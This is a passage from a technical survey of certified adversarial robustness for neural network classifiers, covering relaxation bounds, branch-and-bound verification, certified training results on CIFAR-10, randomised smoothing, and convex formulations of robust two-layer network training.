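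In the example, the upper edges of the triangles for the first and third units are 0.5δ + 0.4 and 0.15 − 0.1875δ. These units have negative output weights, so the program places both on their upper edges. The second unit has a positive weight and takes its lowest permitted value, which is the larger of 0 and −δ. The relaxed margin is then

- 0.39 + 0.1625δ for negative δ,
- 0.39 + 0.3625δ for positive δ.

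Its minimum is 0.26, at δ = −0.8, which is exactly the true worst margin.

The triangle program gives the exact answer here partly because the worst disturbance happens to be at one end of the range, and the upper edge of each triangle meets the ReLU at both ends. If the label were −1, we would need the largest value of f instead, which is 1.1 at δ = −0.5. The triangle program would then give an upper bound of 1.13, and intervals would give 1.16.

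### One backward pass instead of a linear program

Solving a separate program for every image and every wrong class, with a variable for every unit, is too slow for training. Wong and Kolter instead use the program's dual, a maximisation problem in which any permitted choice of variables gives a valid lower bound on the margin. They show that such a bound can be computed with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, much like the pass that computes gradients in ordinary training.

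In a network with one hidden layer, this means replacing each ReLU with a straight line. Units with negative output weights get the upper edge of their triangle, and the others get a line z = αa, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The relaxed margin is linear in the disturbance, so the dual norm gives its minimum, as it did for linear classifiers. In the example, the bound is 0.10 + 0.16α.

Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l), which is 0.5 here, and obtain 0.18. This is below the exact value of 0.26 but still proves that the classification is safe. Later methods adjust α by gradient ascent, which would raise it to 1 here and recover the exact value.

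The triangles also require limits l and u for every hidden unit. The dual norm gives these limits exactly for the first layer. For each later layer, Wong and Kolter compute them by running the same backward pass with that layer's hidden units in place of the final output.

A convolutional network trained with these bounds had a proven test error below 5.8 per cent on MNIST for ℓ∞ disturbances of up to 0.1. A concurrent method based on semidefinite programming, which was limited to two-layer networks, could guarantee only that the error was at most 35 per cent.

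The same check works without the label. If an attacker has moved an input by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the input the network receives. If the bound proves that the prediction is constant within that distance, the attack cannot have changed it. Wong and Kolter can therefore flag every successful attack within the radius, though they also flag some harmless inputs.

### Branch-and-bound

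If a bound is too loose, we can divide the problem and bound each part separately. Splitting the example at δ = 0 is enough to make interval bounds work:

- For δ between 0 and 0.8, the second and third units are inactive, and the margin is at least 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.
- For δ between −0.8 and 0, the first unit is inactive, and the margin is at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

The smaller bound, 0.1, is positive, so the proof is complete. A further split at −0.5 would raise it to 0.2. No unit can switch within any resulting piece, but interval bounds still miss the exact value because they treat the second and third units as independent. The linear program would be exact on each piece.

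Branch-and-bound repeats such splits only where they are needed:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the current region.
2. If the bound is positive, close the region.
3. If an attack finds a mistake there, stop, because the network is not robust.
4. Otherwise, split the region, usually by requiring one ReLU to be active in one part and inactive in the other, and continue with both parts.

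With triangle bounds, the method is complete, meaning that it always finishes, because the problem on a region where no unit can switch is an ordinary linear program. However, the number of regions can double with each ReLU that can switch, and the earlier hardness results imply that no splitting rule can keep the work small for every network unless P = NP.

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, tests verification software on a shared set of problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools had converged on branch-and-bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. It won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International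 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

SobolBox, a 2025 entrant, estimated the range of a network's outputs from samples and local searches, without a sound relaxation. It gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave none. These results illustrate why even a thorough search cannot replace a bound.

Proofs from sound methods have a smaller weakness, which is that many verification algorithms are designed for exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could succeed on one machine and fail on another. Rounding matters mainly when the margin is very close to zero, where it can determine whether a proof holds for the network as it actually runs.

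### The convex barrier

The triangle is the tightest convex set for a single ReLU considered on its own. Tightening the relaxation to avoid splitting therefore requires considering several units together or accounting for how their inputs are related.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, examine how far this can go. They start from the single-neuron barrier, for which they cite Salman and colleagues (2019): relaxations that treat each ReLU separately cannot give exact bounds for ReLU networks in general. The maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1 is enough to show the problem. A network can compute it as

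max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂).

The true maximum is 1. Interval bounds give 2, because each term can reach 1. The triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to be as large as 0.5·(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, so at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the relaxed output can reach 1.5. A relaxation that also uses x₂ can add the constraint relu(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which holds throughout the square and gives the exact bound of 1.

Mao and colleagues prove that even the best possible multi-neuron relaxation fails to give exact bounds on other networks. In one of their examples, two inputs between −1 and 1 pass through a layer with two ReLUs. One pair of input values produces the outputs (2, 0) and another produces (0, 2). Every convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), although no pair of input values produces it. The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the two outputs u₁ and u₂. This sum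 is at least 1 for every output the layer can produce, but 0 at (1, 1). Any relaxation that works one layer at a time therefore returns a lower bound of 0 or less.

Covering several layers at once doesn't remove the barrier. For a relaxation that covers any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them, Mao and colleagues insert extra layers that pass their input on unchanged, so that the relaxation never covers both critical parts of the network together. They show that both the absolute and the relative error can then be arbitrarily large. The result for relative error is more informative, because multiplying a network's output weights by 100 also multiplies every absolute error by 100. A relaxation that covers all layers at once is exact, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.

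Two methods provably make a multi-neuron relaxation complete. The first adds ReLUs that clip the network's output to its true range. The new network computes the same function on the permitted inputs, and the relaxation now bounds it exactly. This construction is of no direct use for verification, because it requires the bounds that we want to compute. But it proves that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that such a relaxation bounds exactly. Single-neuron relaxations allow this only for functions of one input.

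The second way is to divide the input region into convex pieces whose images remain convex after every layer. The relaxation is exact on each piece, so combining the pieces gives the exact answer. This is branch-and-bound with a better stopping rule, because it can stop dividing a piece while some units can still switch on it. In the worst case it needs no more pieces than branch-and-bound with single-neuron bounds, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. But each piece takes longer to bound, so the method may not be faster in practice.

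### Training on the bounds

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For the hinge loss, if the margin is guaranteed to be at least 0.18, the worst-case loss is at most 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. For the cross-entropy loss, the bound comes from replacing the correct class's lead over each rival with a lower bound on that lead. Ordinary software can differentiate these bounds, so gradient descent can reduce them.

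Training with interval bounds, the loosest in common use, has usually produced networks with higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds. One reason is that a bound that is loose for an arbitrary network can be tight for a network trained on it. In the example, the interval bound on the worst margin is −0.22 because the third unit can switch on. Gradient descent on the interval bound lowers that unit's constant, and once the constant has fallen from −0.5 to −0.8, the unit stays off throughout the ball. The interval bound and the true worst margin are then both 0.68.

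Another reason is that tighter bounds can be harder to optimise. Suppose a method replaces each ReLU's lower edge with either z = 0 or z = a, whichever leaves the smaller area below the upper edge. The second unit of the example has the symmetric range −0.8 to 0.8, so the two choices tie. A tiny change to the unit's constant can switch the choice and make the bound jump between 0.10 and 0.26. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites work in which Jovanović and colleagues attribute the poor results of tight relaxations to such discontinuities and to the general difficulty of the objective. Some tight bounds, such as those from Wong and Kolter's rule for α, do not jump in this way.

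Loose bounds may not keep this advantage. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that tighter relaxations can certify a richer set of networks, and that researchers are trying to overcome the difficulty of training with them.

Training on interval bounds alone also restricts a network too much, because a unit that never switches near the training inputs contributes less to telling them apart. CIFAR-10 networks trained this way for a radius of 2/255 classified only 67.5 per cent of undisturbed images correctly, and those trained for 8/255 only 48.5 per cent.

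The best recent methods therefore mix the loss under attack with the interval loss:

(1 − κ)·(loss under PGD) + κ·(interval loss).

For the example network, a search that ends at δ = 0.8 finds a hinge loss of 0.32, while the true worst-case loss is 0.74 and the interval loss is 1.22. With κ = 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.41. This is below the true worst-case loss, so a small mixed loss does not guarantee a small worst-case loss. These methods therefore give up the guarantee during training and use branch-and-bound to establish it afterwards.

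The weight of the interval loss, κ, can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. Lowering κ raised accuracy on both undisturbed and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The highest certified accuracies reported for ReLU networks in early and mid-2026 come from methods that also use a second, adversarially trained network as a teacher. De Palma trains the certified network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. Melis and colleagues instead train it to match its class probabilities on attacked images to the teacher's on the undisturbed ones. The table shows percentages of test images, but the certified figures for the two teachers cover only the first 500 images.

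| Network | ℓ∞ radius | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues | 2/255 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| De Palma, average of six runs | 2/255 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| De Palma's teacher | 2/255 | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| Melis and colleagues | 8/255 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| De Palma, average of six runs | 8/255 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |
| De Palma's teacher | 8/255 | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |

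For the networks with certified training, the two bounds are close. The true robust accuracy of Melis and colleagues' network at 8/255 lies between 35.8 and 36.7 per cent, while the teacher's could be anywhere from zero to about 42 per cent. On nearly every image, the verifier either found a mistake by the teacher or reached De Palma's limit of 600 seconds, so the teacher's low certified accuracy doesn't show that it is fragile.

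Certified networks are much less accurate at the larger radius. Melis and colleagues' teacher at 8/255 classified 73.6 per cent of undisturbed images correctly, almost 20 percentage points more than the certified network. Adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard keep more than 70 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Nobody has proved that those networks are as robust as they seem, but if they are even roughly so, someone who cares more about accuracy than proof would reasonably choose one of them over any network in the table.

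Progress at 8/255 has also been slow. Interval training alone reaches a certified accuracy of 35.3 per cent, about half a point below the best ReLU network in the table. SortNet, an older network without ReLUs, reaches 40.4 per cent. By design, its outputs never change by more than its input does. De Palma notes that additional generated images help networks of this kind, so the record may be higher. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also reports gains over earlier methods for ReLU networks, so the table may not contain the best results.

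Certified accuracy can also support a claim about new inputs. If a classifier is chosen before anyone looks at the 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that its certified accuracy on new images from the same distribution is at most 1.2 percentage points below its test result. A test result of 35.8 per cent would then imply at least 34.6 per cent on new images. Researchers often use the same test images to compare methods and settings, which can break the condition that the classifier was chosen without them.

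### Larger networks

The certified networks in the table have only seven layers. On a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images, De Palma's method certifies 14.1 per cent of images at a radius of 1/255 and classifies 28.6 per cent correctly without an attack.

Verification tools are also tried on much larger networks. The largest in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. A network's parameter count is a poor measure of what a verifier can do, because an attempt may end without an answer and a proof for one pixel is far easier than a proof for a full ball. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A third has two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models but have fewer than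 80,000 parameters each. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, avoids analysing the network's layers altogether. It turns a classifier into a new one by adding Gaussian noise to the input many times and returning the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading class has probability p above one half, then no disturbance with an ℓ2 norm below

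σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the new classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that moving the centre of the noise by a distance r can lower the probability of any outcome from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This stays above one half as long as r is below the stated radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

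The method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size or design. But p can't be computed exactly for a large network, so one estimates a lower bound from, say, thousands of noisy copies of the input, and the certificate has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so each protected prediction requires running the network many times.

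Smoothing works best against ℓ2 disturbances. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255.

### Certificates do not find the best network

Relaxation and branch-and-bound restore the evaluation guarantee for a network with fixed parameters, one input at a time, but they do not make training convex. For example, interval bounds are exact for the earlier one-unit network with the score relu(w·x), yet certified training that starts at w = −1 would still never change w.

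A certificate for a neural network gives no information about other parameters, whereas the linear lower bounds for convex models do. De Palma's six runs at 8/255 used the same method, but their certified accuracies varied enough that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean is ±0.5 percentage points. Branch-and-bound can show which of the six networks certifies the most images, but not whether a seventh run would do better.

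De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius, because networks such as SortNet do better there. Different training methods give similar results, which fits this explanation, but the methods could also all be failing to find good parameters. No lower bound over all ReLU networks exists, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

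## Networks and restricted problems for which guarantees return

Some researchers obtain stronger guarantees by changing the training problem. They replace the limit on disturbances with a penalty, restrict the network to two layers, assume the network is very wide, or assume a linear classifier can separate the data.

### Penalising disturbances instead of limiting them

Sinha and colleagues let the attacker choose a disturbance of any size but charge for it. With an ℓ2 cost, the penalised loss of an example is

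φ(θ; x, y) = max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) − (γ/2)·‖δ‖₂²,

where the user chooses the price γ. Suppose the loss is smooth in the input, meaning that its gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved. Along any straight line, the slope of the loss then rises at a rate of at most K, while the penalty lowers the total slope at rate γ. If γ exceeds K, the total slope falls everywhere at a rate of at least γ − K. The objective is therefore strongly concave in δ, so it has a single maximum and no poor local maxima.

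A gradient search finds this maximum quickly. The gradient is zero where δ = ∇ₓL(θ; x + δ, y)/γ, and a gradient step of size 1/γ evaluates the right-hand side at the current δ and uses the result as the new δ. Each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most K/γ, so with γ = 2K the error at least halves. For example, suppose the loss is 1 + sin δ, so that K = 1, and γ = 2. Starting from 0, the search moves to 0.5, 0.439, 0.453 and then 0.450, the solution to three decimal places.

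Because the worst disturbance is unique, Danskin's theorem gives an ordinary gradient, and the penalised loss has no kinks in θ if the original loss is also smooth in θ.

### What the penalty certifies

By definition, the loss at any disturbance δ is at most φ + (γ/2)·‖δ‖₂². Averaging over the examples gives an upper bound. If the average of ½‖δᵢ‖₂² is at most ρ, then

average loss ≤ γρ + average penalised loss.

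The bound covers every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the data, where the distance is the average transport cost. With 100 inputs and ρ = 0.005, the attacker may move every input by 0.1, or one input by 1 and leave the others unchanged. Setting ρ = ε²/2 covers all disturbances in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around each input, so the bound also applies to the usual min-max problem.

In the example, the penalised loss is 1.232 and the bound is 1.232 + ε²:

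| Radius ε | Upper bound | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.272 | 1.199 |
| 0.45 | 1.435 | 1.435 |
| 1 | 2.232 | 1.841 |

The bound is exact only near radius 0.45, the size of the disturbance that solves the penalised problem. A lower penalty weight γ would increase this radius, but only up to 0.74 if γ must be at least K = 1. An exact bound at radius 1 would need γ = 0.54, for which the argument no longer guarantees concavity. In general, the solution's length is at most the largest gradient length divided by γ, so a large γ restricts the method to small disturbances.

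For new inputs from the same distribution, Sinha and colleagues add an error term that shrinks as 1/√n. They warn that it may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it from their plots of the certificate. Applying the bound directly to a set of labelled test inputs avoids the term, but the result then covers only those inputs.

### Why the activations must be smooth

ReLU networks have no finite K, because their gradient jumps when a unit switches. No quadratic penalty, however large, can remove this kink. For example, relu(δ) − 50δ² is not concave even though γ = 100, because its value at δ = 0 is 0, which is less than 0.00125, the average of its values at −0.005 and 0.005.

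The certificate can then be false. For the earlier network with three hidden units, the hinge loss and γ = 2, a search from just right of zero stops at δ = 0.2 with a penalised loss of 0.04. This gives a bound of 1.04 on the worst-case loss for |δ| ≤ 1, but the actual worst-case loss is 1.3. The true maximum of the penalised loss is 0.46, at δ = −1.4, which gives a valid bound of 1.46.

Sinha and colleagues therefore use exponential linear units, which return a for positive a and e^a − 1 for negative a, so the slope has no jump. The constant K still depends on all the weights. They check concavity only approximately, by computing the curvature of the loss at each training input. On an MNIST network, they found the penalised problem strongly concave for 98 per cent of the training images. For the remaining 2 per cent, there is no guarantee that the search found the maximum.

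In these experiments, every training method reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on undisturbed digits. Under small PGD attacks, the penalised method made fewer errors than networks trained with PGD at a matching ℓ2 radius. Under large attacks, it did worse than other methods. The penalised method took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, similar to other forms of adversarial training.

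The outer problem remains non-convex. Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the penalised objective shrinks like 1/√T over T training steps, down to a level set by the error of the inner search. The method therefore comes with guarantees for evaluating the objective and reaching a nearly flat point, but not for finding the optimum.

### Two-layer networks as convex problems

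In 2020 Pilanci and Ergen found a way to train a two-layer ReLU network to its global optimum. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, describe the method and extend it to min-max training. The network's score is

a₁·relu(u₁·x) + … + a_m·relu(u_m·x),

and training minimises a convex loss plus β/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The conversion works as follows:

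1. Each hidden unit is active on some training inputs and inactive on the rest. As u varies, only finitely many such activation patterns can occur.
2. For a fixed pattern, the unit's output on the training inputs is linear in u. It is u·x where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere.
3. One vector v = |a|·u can replace the two layers' weights, which removes the product that made the problem non-convex. The cheapest way to split v back into a and u has |a| = ‖u‖₂ and costs β‖v‖₂.
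4. If two units share a pattern and the sign of a, adding their vectors merges them into one unit with the same pattern. This never raises the penalty.

The new problem has two vectors for each pattern, v for positive output weights and w for negative ones. Linear constraints keep each vector within its pattern. The problem is convex and has the same optimal value as the original if the network is wide enough, and a width of n + 1 always suffices.

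For a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, squared loss and β = 0.2, the convex problem is to minimise (1 − v + w)² + 0.2·(v + w) over non-negative v and w. The solution is v = 0.9 and w = 0, so the network needs one unit with u = a ≈ 0.95. Gradient descent on the original weights can get stuck if u starts out negative, but the convex problem has no suboptimal points where descent can get stuck.

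The difficulty is the number of patterns, which is at most 2r·(e(n − 1)/r)^r, where r is the rank of the data matrix and e is about 2.718. This bound grows polynomially with n for a fixed rank, but exponentially with r. For n = 60,000 inputs and r = 784, it is about 10^1820.

### Sampling the patterns

In practice, one draws random weight vectors and keeps only the patterns they produce. *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) proved that after enough draws, one more random pattern is unlikely to lower the training loss. For 1,000 examples, 100,099 patterns ensure with 90 per cent confidence that the chance of another pattern lowering the loss is at most 10 per cent. An improved condition in the 2022 paper reduces the number of patterns to about 20,100.

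The later paper calls the resulting network nearly optimal, but the theorem does not prove this. A pattern that random sampling rarely finds could still lower the loss a great deal, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly bound the distance to the true optimum.

Their experiments also show that a lower training loss does not always improve results on new inputs. They trained networks without disturbances to distinguish handwritten 2s from 8s, using 24 sampled patterns and the squared loss. They ran ADMM, an algorithm that splits the convex problem into simpler parts, for only ten steps.

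| Method | Training loss | Test accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex problem, general solver | 1.1 | 71.0% | 14,879 |
| Convex problem, ADMM | 223 | 98.9% | 802 |
| Gradient descent on the original weights | 422 | 98.9% | 74 |

The most accurate solution of the training problem was by far the worst classifier, which Bai and colleagues attribute to overfitting. With the cross-entropy loss, the same solver reached 98.2 per cent, so the poor performance depends on the loss.

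### The robust version is only an upper bound

Disturbing an input may switch some hidden units on or off, and then the convex problem no longer describes the network. Bai and colleagues prevent this by requiring every hidden unit to keep its state throughout the ball around each training input. For ℓ∞ disturbances, a unit that is active at x must satisfy v·x ≥ ε‖v‖₁, and an inactive one must satisfy −v·x ≥ ε‖v‖₁.

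Under these constraints the network is linear within each ball, with some weight vector θ_k around input k. The worst-case hinge loss is then the same as for a linear classifier,

[1 − y_k(θ_k·x_k) + ε‖θ_k‖₁]₊,

and the whole problem is convex. The solution has an exactly known worst-case training loss, even if one uses only a sample of the patterns.

However, the constraints exclude every network in which a unit switches inside a ball, so the optimum is only an upper bound on the best worst-case loss. The gap can be large. In one example, the training inputs are 0.05 and 1, both labelled +1, with ε = 0.1, no constant terms and a negligible weight penalty. The ball around 0.05 contains zero, where every unit switches, so the constraints force all weights to zero and the average hinge loss is 1. The score 1.2·relu(x) has an average worst-case loss of 0.5, which is the true optimum.

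The number of patterns also grows, because the list must include the patterns of every disturbed version of the data. In the worst case there are 2^n patterns, although Bai and colleagues expect far fewer when ε is small.

They tested the robust method on 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, reduced to 147 numbers each. It was more accurate than PGD training on both undisturbed and attacked images. It also reached a lower training objective, which suggests that PGD training had not found the best network. Under PGD attack, it was also more accurate than training with Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation, which reached 58.7 per cent, and an earlier semidefinite method, which reached 40.5 per cent. However, the dataset is too small for us to conclude much about ordinary image classifiers.

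### Polynomial activations make the robust problem exact

Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, replace the ReLU with the quadratic approximation 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47. The score of a two-layer network is then a quadratic function of the input, which is tractable to minimise over a single ℓ2 ball.

The proof uses the S-procedure, a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions. A quadratic margin q(δ) is at least t throughout a ball of radius ε > 0 if and only if some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

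q(δ) − t − λ·(ε² − ‖δ‖₂²) ≥ 0 for every δ, inside the ball or not.

For example, the earlier quadratic score 2x² − 1 has the margin 1 − 2δ² around the input 0 with label −1. For ε = 0.5, choosing λ = 2 gives 1 − 2δ² = 0.5 + 2·(0.25 − δ²). The last term is nonnegative in the ball, so the margin there is at least 0.5. Requiring the margin to be at least an expression of this form for every δ is a convex condition on a matrix, which a semidefinite program can include for each training example.

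Kuelbs and colleagues prove that this program has the same optimum as the non-convex min-max problem if the network is wide enough. For inputs of length d, at most 2(d + 1) hidden units are needed. The theorem also requires hidden weight vectors of length 1 and a penalty on the absolute values of the output weights.

| Convex problem | Activation | Disturbances | Optimum compared with the original |
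|---|---|---|---|
| Pilanci and Ergen | ReLU | none | equal, with all patterns |
| Bai and colleagues | ReLU | ℓ∞ and other norm balls | upper bound |
| Kuelbs and colleagues | quadratic | ℓ2 ball | equal |

The quadratic version avoids activation patterns, but it still requires a lot of computation. For images of 784 pixels, the two unknown matrices contain 617,010 free numbers, and each training image adds its own condition on a 785-by-785 matrix.

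On a small breast cancer dataset, the robust and ordinary quadratic networks both classified 99.3 per cent of undisturbed test inputs correctly. Under ℓ∞ disturbances of 0.9, the robust network's accuracy fell to 76.4 per cent and the ordinary network's to 15.0 per cent. A single sign step generated these disturbances and may miss worse ones, and the theorem covers ℓ2 balls, not ℓ∞ ones. The exact distance to the decision boundary, which can be computed for these networks, is better evidence. The average distance grew as the training radius rose to about 1.5, with almost no loss of accuracy on undisturbed inputs. At radii above about 2.3, the network predicted the majority class for every input.

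For CIFAR-10, Kuelbs and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of a deep network. A ReLU version of the method raised accuracy under attack at radius 8/255 from 17.0 to 40.1 per cent, while accuracy on undisturbed images fell only from 94.0 to 92.0 per cent. But the convex problem bounds disturbances to the features entering those two layers, so it provides no guarantee against changes to pixels. The attack may also have been weak, since PGD left Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network with far lower accuracy at the same radius. Kuelbs and colleagues mainly compared their method with sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks parameters whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. A comparison with PGD training would have been more informative.

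### Very wide networks

One can also prove convergence by making assumptions about the network while leaving the training algorithm largely unchanged. Suppose the network has m hidden units with a smooth activation and output weights of size 1/√m. If every hidden weight moves by c/√m in the direction that raises the score, the score changes by about m·(1/√m)·(c/√m) = c to first order, and the second-order change is about c²/√m. With m = 10,000 and c = 1, the first-order change is about 1 and the second-order change about 0.01.

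A very wide network can fit its data while each weight hardly changes. Over such small changes, its score is almost linear in the weights, so the training loss is nearly convex in them. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime because the network behaves much like a kernel machine. As with kernel machines, the score is still nonlinear in the input, so the worst disturbance is no easier to find.

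Gao and colleagues (2019) and Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) proved that adversarial training converges in this regime. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, by Mianjy and Arora, notes that Gao and colleagues need smooth activations and a width that grows exponentially with the input length, while Zhang and colleagues allow ReLUs and need only polynomial width. Both results require starting weights drawn at random in a particular way, and guarantee a small training loss under the attack used in training. That guarantee covers the worst disturbance only if the attack finds it, and neither paper proves that PGD does.

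### Separable data

Mianjy and Arora do analyse the attack, and their proof holds for any width and any bounded starting weights. But it makes a strong assumption about the data, that some linear classifier with weights of ℓ2 length 1 gives every input a margin of at least s, where s exceeds the attack radius ε. That linear classifier is already robust, and min-max training of a linear model would find a robust one without a network. Mianjy and Arora concede this, but point out that no earlier proof covered adversarial training of networks even in such a simple setting.

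Their network has two layers and uses the leaky ReLU, max(κa, a), with κ between 0 and 1. Training changes only the hidden layer. Their attack maximises −ln(1 + e^m), where m is the margin, instead of the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)). Both functions are largest where the margin is smallest, so the worst disturbance is the same. When the margin is large, however, the logistic loss is almost flat, while the new objective has a slope of magnitude close to 1, so the gradient no longer vanishes when the network is overconfident.

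The theorem bounds the error on new inputs, not just the training loss. It covers every ℓ2 disturbance that stays within the radius and makes the network wrong by at least some amount β, measured with the hidden weights scaled to total length 1. If the output weights are ±1/√m, β must be at least 2ε(1 − κ), which is 0.36 when κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. For inputs of length at most 1, scores under attack are at most 1.2 in size, so the theorem does not cover disturbances that produce a wrong answer with a score smaller than 30 per cent of that maximum.

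Mianjy and Arora note that shrinking the output weights can make β as small as desired, but this also shrinks every score in the same proportion. For given hidden weights, the theorem therefore still excludes the same disturbances. The proof covers every harmful disturbance only when κ = 1, where the network is linear.

The required number of training steps grows as the radius ε approaches s. For inputs of length at most 1 and s = 0.3, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the bound on the number of steps nearly five times as large.

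The altered attack also caused more errors than the standard one in a test outside the theorem. On an ordinary network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, a PGD attack with ℓ2 radius 2 caused a test error of 0.3 per cent with the logistic loss and 25.6 per cent with the new objective. After the network was trained against standard ℓ2 PGD, the errors were 0.2 and 3.4 per cent. But using the new objective in training on CIFAR-10 made almost no difference. With 32 attack steps at 8/255, accuracy under a standard PGD attack was 48.9 per cent with the usual loss and 48.8 per cent with the new one.
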